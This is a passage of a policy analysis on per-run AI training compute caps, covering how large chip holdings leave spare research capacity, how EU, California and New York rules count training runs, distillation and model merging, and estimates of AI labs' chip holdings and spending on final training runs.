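# Per-run training caps and the research advantage of large AI chip holdings

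## What a per-run training cap limits and what it leaves free

A per-run training cap is a legal limit on the computation used in any one AI training run. Since at least 2023, people worried about very powerful AI have proposed such caps to stop companies from building ever larger general-purpose systems while leaving smaller and more specialised ones alone. Because the cap applies to each run separately, a company can still do as many training runs and smaller experiments, and run as many copies of a finished model at once, as its supply of AI chips allows. Two companies could obey the same cap and train models of the same size while one does a hundred times as much computing as the other. This raises the worry that, under such a cap, the lead in AI might go to whoever has the most chips.

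### Training, inference and the units

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training sets those numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as an iterative process in which the computer exposes the model to a large amount of data and adjusts the parameters bit by bit. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, whether for a customer or for the company's own staff. A company trains a given model once, apart from any later fine-tuning, and can then run it as often as its chips allow.

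Both activities consist of arithmetic, and "compute" is the usual word for the amount of it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the size of a run of 10^25.

Somewhat confusingly, "compute" can also mean the speed of the hardware, in FLOP per second. The relation is the one between kilowatt-hours and kilowatts: one is an amount, the other a rate. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Run it for a week and it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. That figure assumes the chip works flat out. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and engineers call the fraction of top speed that they actually get the utilisation.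 So:

total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each × utilisation × seconds of running

A per-run cap limits the left-hand side of that equation for each run. A thousand chips running for a hundred days and ten thousand running for ten days reach the same total, so they count the same under the cap. A company's holdings, meaning all the AI chips it can use, whether owned or rented, belong on the right-hand side. Holdings are usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor.

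### Caps and reporting thresholds

Existing law already contains compute thresholds that look like caps but only trigger extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The company may argue that its model is less capable than the training compute would suggest, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026, but they do not stop a company from training a model with 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

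The United States had a similar rule at 10^26 FLOP, under a 2023 executive order that is no longer in force. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares these two regimes with a voluntary British code and finds that none of the three imposes any obligation on inference.

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds of this sort, and people who propose caps rely on most of the same reasons. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it performs. A developer can calculate the compute before training starts, and an outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. But Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They recommend it as a first filter, with closer tests of the model to decide which safeguards it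 needs.

Setting the right compute level matters much more for a cap than for a regulatory threshold. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the company has to do paperwork and can argue for an exemption. A cap at the wrong level forbids the harmless model outright, or permits a dangerous one that happens to be small. A cap also causes more problems as it becomes outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months, and the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* now lists that threshold as under review. Each model over the threshold requires a notification, whereas a cap at the same level would have made tens of models illegal and presumably created a lot of pressure to raise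 it.

### Why proposals for tools and narrow AI use run caps

Most proposals for a hard limit on run size aim to keep AI either narrow (good at one kind of task, such as reading medical scans) or tool-like (dependent on a person to direct it). Neither property is easy to write into a law that has to work before a model is built. Nobody can test how general a model is until it exists, but a company knows the size of a training run beforehand. The most general systems have also had the largest runs, while many narrow systems need far less compute, so a ceiling on run size should block most of the first group and allow most of the second. Because run size is only a proxy, the ceiling will be wrong in particular cases.

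*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an early version of such a cap, under which a single international facility would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Everywhere else, member states would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute and require cloud companies to block them. The suggested limit was 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU asks only for a notification. Runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold" would face audits and reporting, and runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default.

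Hausenloy and colleagues argue for limiting compute mostly on practical grounds. Chips are physical objects, and large collections of them are hard to hide. Data and algorithms change from year to year, but every AI system needs computing power, so one limit can cover many designs. Narrow systems for medical imaging or fraud detection would continue as before. The main weakness, which they recognized, is that better algorithms let people build stronger models with the same compute, so they proposed lowering the limit over time.

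The more detailed proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. In *Chapter 8* of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Software, by contrast, is something anyone can copy at almost no cost and send across a border. Aguirre wants definitions to be as precise as possible for anything a government prohibits rather than manages, and an amount of computation is about the most precise definition available in this field.

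In its appendixes, *Keep the Future Human* proposes caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one, which would hold until an international agreement lifted them. Companies would have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, so this scheme also has a threshold below its cap. A new international agency could lower the limits to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if that proved safe. Further rules, not based on compute alone, would sort systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems strong in all three would face the heaviest requirements, while narrow, weak or passive ones could escape the strictest legal liability.

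The second limit, on speed, makes Aguirre's scheme stricter than a pure run cap, but it only partly deals with large chip holdings. An H100 has a top speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so the limit of 10^20 corresponds to about 100,000 chips running one AI system. An owner of a million chips could run ten such systems side by side, each at the limit, if they worked on separate problems. If the systems pass work to one another, they may well count as one system and exceed the limit, because the appendix counts every computation that could have changed a given output.

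The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes regulating the shares of total compute that a company devotes to outside customers and to safety research, rather than the size of its training runs.

### How many runs a stock of chips can buy

How much freedom does a run cap leave to someone with a lot of chips? This takes only multiplication and division. The top speed of an H100 is close to 10^15 FLOP per second; Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, use 9.89 × 10^14 for a sister chip with the same top speed. For the main part of training they assume a utilisation somewhere between 15% and 35%. Take the favourable end, 35%. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip produces

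10^15 × 0.35 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

A million H100s then produce about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP a year, and ten thousand produce about 1.1 × 10^26. Dividing these totals by the cap gives the number of runs at the cap that each owner could complete in a year if the chips did nothing else. The last column, calculated the same way, shows how many chips it takes to finish one such run in 100 days.

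| Per-run cap | Full-size runs a year with 1,000,000 H100s | Full-size runs a year with 10,000 H100s | H100s needed for one full-size run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 1,100 | about 11 | about 3,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 110 | about 1 | about 33,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 11 | about a tenth | about 330,000 |

The chip's top speed is a technical specification, but the utilisation is an estimate. At 15% utilisation, every count of runs falls by more than half, so 1,100 becomes about 470. The two holdings are illustrative, and so is the assumption that every chip spends the whole year on training, which no company with customers could do. The ratio between the two owners stays at 100 to 1 in every row as long as both use their chips in the same way.

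Without a cap, if each owner put all its chips on one run for 100 days, the larger would reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP and the smaller about 3 × 10^25, so the larger owner's biggest model would have a hundred times the training compute. A cap of 10^25 FLOP removes that difference by limiting both to the same training compute, and this is the main thing it achieves. But the larger owner then needs only about 3,300 chips for its 100-day run, and the other 996,700 are free for other uses.

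A stricter cap makes the largest models more equal in size but spare capacity less equal. A cap of 10^27 equalises run size only among companies that can reach it, which takes hundreds of thousands of chips. The owner of ten thousand chips would need about nine years for a single run of that size, so it is limited by its lack of chips rather than by the cap. Lowering the cap to 10^25 lets far more companies match the largest legal run. It also reduces the share of a year's compute that the big owner uses for such a run from about 9% to less than 0.1%, which leaves that owner with more compute for everything else.

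### The argument in four premises

Spare capacity is an advantage only if its owner can use it to make progress. Four things must be true for the table to support the conclusion that total holdings, not run size, decide who advances under a cap.

1. The cap binds single runs and not their sum. In Aguirre's scheme this is explicit: if a company trains several models and people discard most of them, the discarded ones do not count towards the total of the one it keeps. How firmly the cap holds even for a single model depends on the rules for counting a run, since a company might otherwise chain several legal runs into one large one.

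2. Most research compute lies outside final training runs. Research compute is everything a company spends on making AI more capable, including experiments, the generation of training data, and AI systems that help the researchers. The final training run is the one that produces the model a company releases or uses. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. These are shares of money. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of the actual operations is probably somewhat higher.

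3. Experiments below the cap, and inference, still make AI better. If they did not, the 996,700 spare chips would earn money from customers and do little for the next model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various compute limits, and concludes that caps alone would probably not slow progress in algorithms dramatically. On inference, Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. That is an illustration and not a measurement.

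4. Rivals with fewer chips cannot make up the difference. This looks like the shakiest of the four. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can learn from publications and rumours, train on the output of the leaders' models, or just take heart from knowing that something is possible, and so skip many of the costly experiments. Their figures do not settle how much this saves: MiniMax's high share for final runs fits the idea, Z.ai's does not, and there are only three companies. A cap could even make copying easier. Without one, a follower who learns the leader's method may still be unable to afford a run of the leader's size. With one, the follower needs enough chips for a single full-size run, which at 10^25 FLOP is a few thousand.

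## What counts as one training run

A law that limits "a training run" to 10^25 FLOP has to define which jobs count as part of the same run, because companies rarely build a model in one uninterrupted job. They begin with pre-training, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict a very large body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions or reason through problems. Much of this later work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. The company may also use other models to write training text, or combine several models into one.

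A narrow rule would count each continuous job separately, while a cumulative rule adds up everything that went into the finished model. The laws in force are cumulative, though they differ on what "everything" includes.

### The rules now in use

The most detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to work out whether a model passes the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A company generally counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including every stage of training, the generation of private training data, and the earlier training of any model whose parameters went into the new one. It can leave out safety tests, the training of helper models such as those that score answers during reinforcement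 learning, and research that contributed only through what people learned from it.

California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has a shorter list. It sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. The definition does not mention generated data. New York adopted almost the same wording in March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

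Passing any of these thresholds brings extra duties, such as assessing risks or publishing safety plans, but none of the three laws forbids a training run because of its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superhuman AI. The treaty defines a run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings, if those searches update parameters. Post-training, meaning any training after pre-training, has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, which also applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty.

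Denain and Wu use another convention in their estimates of final training runs. They count pre-training and post-training together, but if a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they count the base only once. This makes sense for adding up what a company spent. A cap limits the compute that goes into each model, so it needs to count the base's training compute toward every model built on it.

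Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and makes ten specialised versions with another 10^24 each. It has used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in all, which is the right figure for a compute budget. Each version took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, including the base model's training, which is the right figure to compare with a cap. Adding up the ten versions' totals would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too high because it counts the base model's training ten times.

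### Fine-tuning and later reinforcement learning

With a cap of 10^25, all ten of those versions are legal under either rule, and a hundred would be too. A cumulative rule limits how much compute can build up in one model, but not how many models can share an ancestor. An owner of many chips can therefore produce a separate version for every field it cares about, while an owner of few chips has to choose among fields.

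The two rules give different results when a model is trained in successive stages. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites reports that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training to train Grok 4, and puts the post-training at about 10^26 FLOP. The total would be around 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a narrow rule would count the stages as two runs, each right at the limit, while a cumulative rule would add them together and put the model at twice the limit.

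The narrow rule would allow a third job of the same size, or a tenth. It would also have to define when a job ends, which is difficult because large training runs often stop and restart after hardware failures. If an hour's pause started a new count, the cap would limit very little. Otherwise, the law would need another way to decide whether two jobs belong together. The obvious test is whether the second continues from the parameters that the first produced, but that would make the rule close to a cumulative one.

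The European Commission treats all training that a company does on its own model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model, both before and after release. Under an earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a company's own modification would have produced a "distinct model" if it used more than a third of the compute at which the relevant duties begin, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. A cap should probably not adopt that rule, because if a distinct model also meant a fresh count, a company could reset its total by making a large enough modification.

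The final guidelines keep the one-third test but apply it to a different situation, in which one company modifies another's model. The second company takes on a provider's legal duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the modification must use more than 2 × 10^24. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The European Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly. It describes the test as mainly forward-looking because few modifications are currently that large.

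The one-third threshold is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for a modified model, but it would not work as a cap. Three companies in a row could each add slightly less than a third of the compute already used for the model, and the last version would have taken nearly 2.4 times the original compute without any of them reaching the threshold. A cap would have to count the total across all the companies. The guidelines' counting method already does this, because a company that starts from existing parameters includes the compute that produced them.

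### Generated text and distillation

Companies increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data generated by running an earlier model, o1, many times. Generating text is inference, so a rule that defines training narrowly would not count the compute used for it toward the cap.

The amounts can be large. For a standard language model, the European Commission's guidelines give the training compute as roughly

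6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, because the model only has to run and does not have to adjust itself. If the model that writes the text has ten times as many parameters as the model that learns from it, writing a token costs 20 units of compute and learning from it costs 6. If the company then throws away nine tokens out of ten and keeps only the best, the ratio becomes 200 to 6.

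The European Commission tells companies to count the compute used to generate training text, including text they discard. In its example, a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the company needed all of them to find the 10. Compute used to generate publicly accessible text does not count, since that text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

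In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher, usually by training on its output. The rules for a cap must specify whether the student's total includes the teacher's training compute. If it does, no model trained at the cap could have a legal student. For example, under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP from a teacher trained with 10^25 would have a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The student would be illegal even though it is smaller and probably weaker than its legal teacher. A company that distills a rival's model would also need to know the rival's training compute, which the rival may well keep secret.

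The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. On a plain reading of the guidelines, the total still includes the compute used to produce the teacher's answers, unless those answers are public. New York's law was much stricter at first. According to Cooley, the version the governor signed in December 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model, with no separate compute threshold for the student, but the March amendments removed that provision.

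Leaving a teacher model's training compute out of its student's total is reasonable when there is one teacher, but it creates a larger loophole for a company that can train many. A student could learn from ten models, each specialised in a different field and trained up to the cap, and its own total would rise only by the compute used to generate their answers. The student and its teachers together would have used more than ten times the cap in training compute.

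### A worked case

This hypothetical example uses the formulas above. A company pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. An older model of the same size generates another 10 trillion tokens, and the company fine-tunes the new model on the best 1 trillion of them, then trains it with reinforcement learning. The cap is 10^25 FLOP. The two right-hand columns show the results if the cap used California's or the EU's counting methods.

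| Stage | FLOP | Narrow rule | California's wording | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 × 10^24 | one run | counts | counts |
| Generating the text, including discards | 2.0 × 10^24 | not training | not mentioned | counts |
| Fine-tuning on the text kept | 0.6 × 10^24 | separate run | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 × 10^24 | separate run | counts | counts |
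| Earlier training of the older model | 5.0 × 10^24 | separate run | not mentioned | left out |
| **Figure to compare with the cap** | | **6.0 × 10^24** | **9.6 × 10^24** | **11.6 × 10^24** |

The model is well within the cap under the narrow rule, just within it under California's wording, and over it under the EU's. The California and EU methods are both cumulative, and their totals differ only because of the generated text.

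Measurement error could also determine whether a run exceeds a cap. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, partly because companies have to make them before training is finished. A reported total of 1.16 × 10^25 could therefore mean an actual total of anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^25. That uncertainty is tolerable when crossing the threshold only brings extra duties, but a cap would need either better measurement or a safety margin below the limit.

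### Merged and joined models

A developer could also get around a narrow rule by training several models separately, each within the cap, and combining them afterwards. *MixtureKit* (2025), which presents software for building such systems, distinguishes several ways to do this. In an ensemble, every model answers and the system combines the answers, so running it takes several times as much compute as running one model. In merging, engineers combine the models' parameters, often by simple averaging, into one model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. In a mixture of experts, the separately trained parts stay distinct inside one network, and a small component called a router sends each token to one or a few of them.

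Joining models can take very little new training. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes PHATGOOSE, a method that leaves the finished experts unchanged and trains only the routing between them. Under a narrow rule, the last job could therefore be tiny even though the system contained many full-size runs. The EU's method closes this gap by adding up the compute used to train all the parameters that went into the merged model. If a base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and eight branches took 4 × 10^24 each, the total is 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times a cap of 10^25. It is less clear whether the EU guidelines cover an ensemble, because its members never combine their parameters.

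Published results suggest that a company's gains from merging models would level off fairly quickly as it added more of them. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) merged up to nine expert models from different fields, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. About 60% of the experts, or five or six of the nine, were enough for over 90% of the measured improvement, and larger models needed fewer experts to get close to their best result. With nine experts, the average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) fell from 0.739 at the smallest size to 0.430 at the largest, but this drop does not measure the benefit of merging because larger models predict text better anyway.

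Training each expert for longer can make the merged model worse. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image models fine-tuned for 2,048 steps scored 90.0% on their own tasks, against 88.4% after 256 steps. Yet for three common merging methods, the merged models were about 3 percentage points more accurate when the experts had stopped at 256 steps. In language models, longer training improved the experts from 78.2% to 81.9% but lowered the merged models' accuracy by at least 2.4 points. These were fine-tuning experiments, much smaller than a frontier run, so the numbers may not carry over. The results are still evidence against the idea that a company could train ten experts to the limit and simply average them.

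*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) attributes such failures to specialists drifting towards incompatible parameter settings. Its remedy is to train every branch on a mixture of all the subjects, with extra weight on one. In another variant, the branches merge after a short round of training, and the next round starts from the merged model. This process looks a lot like one long training run in instalments, and a cumulative rule would treat it as one.

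These results compare merged models with the models they were made from or with other merges, so they do not show whether ten joined runs at the cap would match a single run ten times as large. The early flattening suggests that simple merging would fall well short, though routers and repeated rounds might do better.

### What a cumulative rule leaves free

The choice of rule greatly affects the size of the biggest model a large owner can build. Under a narrow cap of 10^25 FLOP, the owner of a million H100s could do roughly 1,100 full-size runs in a year and, in principle, put all of them into one model. A cumulative cap limits that model to 10^25 FLOP in total, including the computing used to produce private training data. But the cap doesn't reduce the owner's total computing, so the owner can train some full-size models purely as teachers, or spend nearly everything on experiments.

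A cumulative rule can miss experiments because it counts the compute behind the parameters and data passed on to a model, and a successful experiment may pass on neither. *MergeMix* (2026), for example, looks for the best mixture of training data. The usual method would train a trial model on each of ten candidate mixtures, using 200 billion tokens each, or 2 trillion in total. MergeMix instead trains four experts on 5 billion tokens each, merges them in different proportions, and uses each merge as a stand-in for a model trained on that mixture. This takes 20 billion tokens, a hundredth as many. The company carries only a list of proportions into its real training run, so under the EU's method the experiments would probably not count, whether they used 20 billion tokens or 2 trillion. If the company kept the merged experts as its product, their training would count in full.

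The uncounted compute can easily exceed the counted compute. Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, from a technical book on post-training, estimates that developing a post-training recipe can take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. For one such recipe, Tülu 3, the team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on models with about 7 billion parameters. In the worked case above, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took a combined 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At the appendix's ratio, developing the recipe for those stages would have taken between 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 4 to 36 times the cap, and none of it would count toward the model's total.

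Research experiments are hard to include in a per-model count. An experiment that reveals a better training method improves every model the company builds afterwards. Counting all of the experiment's compute toward each of those models would soon put every new model over the cap, and dividing it among them requires knowing how many models will use the method. If the company publishes the result, its competitors' models benefit too, and nobody would want to count the experiment toward those models as well.

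The EU's exemption also assumes that people do the learning. Its July 2025 wording covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". When an AI system runs the experiments, draws the conclusions and rewrites the training code, it is unclear whether the exemption still applies, and the compute is just as hard to assign to one model. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit training and directly restrict research into better AI algorithms, rather than stretching the definition of a run to cover all such work.

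## How many chips AI companies use, and for what

The earlier arithmetic assumed a company with a million H100s, and several companies now have about that many or more. The share of their compute that a per-run cap would not affect depends on how they divide it among final training runs, other research and customers. There is less evidence on that division than on how many chips they have, and most of it comes from documents that companies wrote for investors.

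### Owning, renting and using

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google owns the most, around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Most of that is TPUs, the AI chips Google designs itself. All five companies except Meta run large cloud businesses, which rent chips to other firms.

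OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest renters of AI chips and own very little hardware. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each get only part of their parent company's chips. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, including Anthropic, and runs Google's Gemini models for paying companies. Meta needs a large share of its chips to choose which posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram.

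An experiment runs equally well on a rented chip and an owned one, so the number of chips a company can use is the right measure of its research capacity. Ownership matters more for how that number might change. Google could give DeepMind a bigger share of its chips, at least as contracts with outside customers run out. A renter depends on what others will rent to it, but its supply can grow very quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic rents all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 made up about half of the computing capacity that xAI, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, had at the end of 2025.

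It isn't always clear which chips to count as an AI company's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, which may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. Epoch AI leaves those chips out because OpenAI probably can't move them to research. It includes the chips on which cloud companies serve Anthropic's models, roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them.

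### The estimates for December 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best public estimates of how many chips the largest American AI developers can use, including those for research and for serving customers. The data does not yet include Chinese developers, so it cannot show how the two countries compare.

| Developer | Where its chips mostly come from | Estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
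|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | rented | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | parent company | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | rented | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | parent company | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | parent company | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These figures are in H100-equivalents rather than numbers of physical chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by a chip's theoretical top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI chips handle quickly. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure ignores differences in memory and networking, which affect how close a chip gets to its top speed in practice.

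Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the quality of the evidence varies a lot between companies. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips using the power that each type of Nvidia server draws and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the first.

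The estimate of Anthropic's chips rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. At about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that comes to about 1.19 million H100-equivalents. The memo implies that Anthropic had around three quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap, or the memo's figure could be too high.

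For DeepMind, the calculation goes from the parent company down:

4.98 million owned × 69% installed and running × 46% allocated to DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The last percentage is largely guesswork, and Epoch AI thinks anything from a third to two thirds is plausible. Meta's estimate is also largely guesswork. The figures are too rough to rank the top two labs reliably, or to show that a 20% gap between any two of these labs is real. The differences that matter for a run cap are much larger, such as the hundredfold gap between a company with a million chips and one with ten thousand.

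Together the five estimates come to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. With a three-month delay, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. With a six-month delay, 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, openly available models, and other kinds of AI, such as recommendation and image generation.

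A large developer that wanted more chips could, for now, outbid other users for them, and this has been happening. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. In 2025, by the central estimates, DeepMind's grew nearly fourfold and Anthropic's almost sixfold, while the world's total stock tripled. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that together hold 20% of world compute reach about 80% within five years if their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the total keeps tripling. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

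### Newer figures

The estimates by chip stop at December 2025, but spending figures run to the autumn of 2026. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times the $2.334 billion of the same months in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

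Anthropic's compute spending gives only a rough estimate of how many chips it uses. The company started the year with about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter. By the third quarter, it was spending more than three times as much, which at constant prices would mean close to 4 million H100-equivalents. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, which lowers the estimate to around 3 million. This figure is illustrative and could easily be off by a million in either direction, since the expense covers more than chips and Anthropic may have paid a premium for xAI's data centre.

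Anthropic may also come to own more of the compute it uses. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the filing includes plans for the company to set up its own data centres. Tracking only ownership would miss most of the compute Anthropic uses today, and tracking only cloud contracts might miss a good part of it in a few years.

### What share goes into final runs

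The argument about run caps depends on most research compute being used outside final training runs. No large developer publishes the share that goes to final runs. Denain and Wu put it at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. They divided the estimated cost of each company's final runs by its reported spending on research compute, and both numbers could be wrong.

The figures for OpenAI's 2024 compute spending come from press reports on documents the company showed investors that September, so they are partly forecasts. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If the $1 billion was the whole research cost, the total falls to $4 billion and the share spent on final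 training runs rises from 9.6% to 12%. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total is $7 billion and the share is about 7%.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated cost of final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the final runs together. If all three figures were at the high end, which is unlikely, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24% of the $5 billion, and final runs would still make up a minority of that total.

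For most other models, including the Chinese ones, the method starts from an estimate of the training compute:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu used ranges for both inputs and recalculated the total 50,000 times with values drawn at random. Over their main ranges, 15% to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for price, the same run costs between $12 million and $56 million.

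They also had to match each company's spending to the models it paid for. A company pays for most of the research behind a model some months before releasing it, so they started the spending period one quarter before the release period. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in calendar 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025. If the real delay is longer, the relevant spending happened earlier and was probably lower, which would make the true share spent on final runs higher.

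MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share for final runs is probably too high, because its reported bill covers only compute bought from other companies and leaves out any research on its own machines.

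### From money to operations

A cap is measured in FLOP, but these figures are shares of spending. A dollar buys more FLOP in a final training run than in experiments, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

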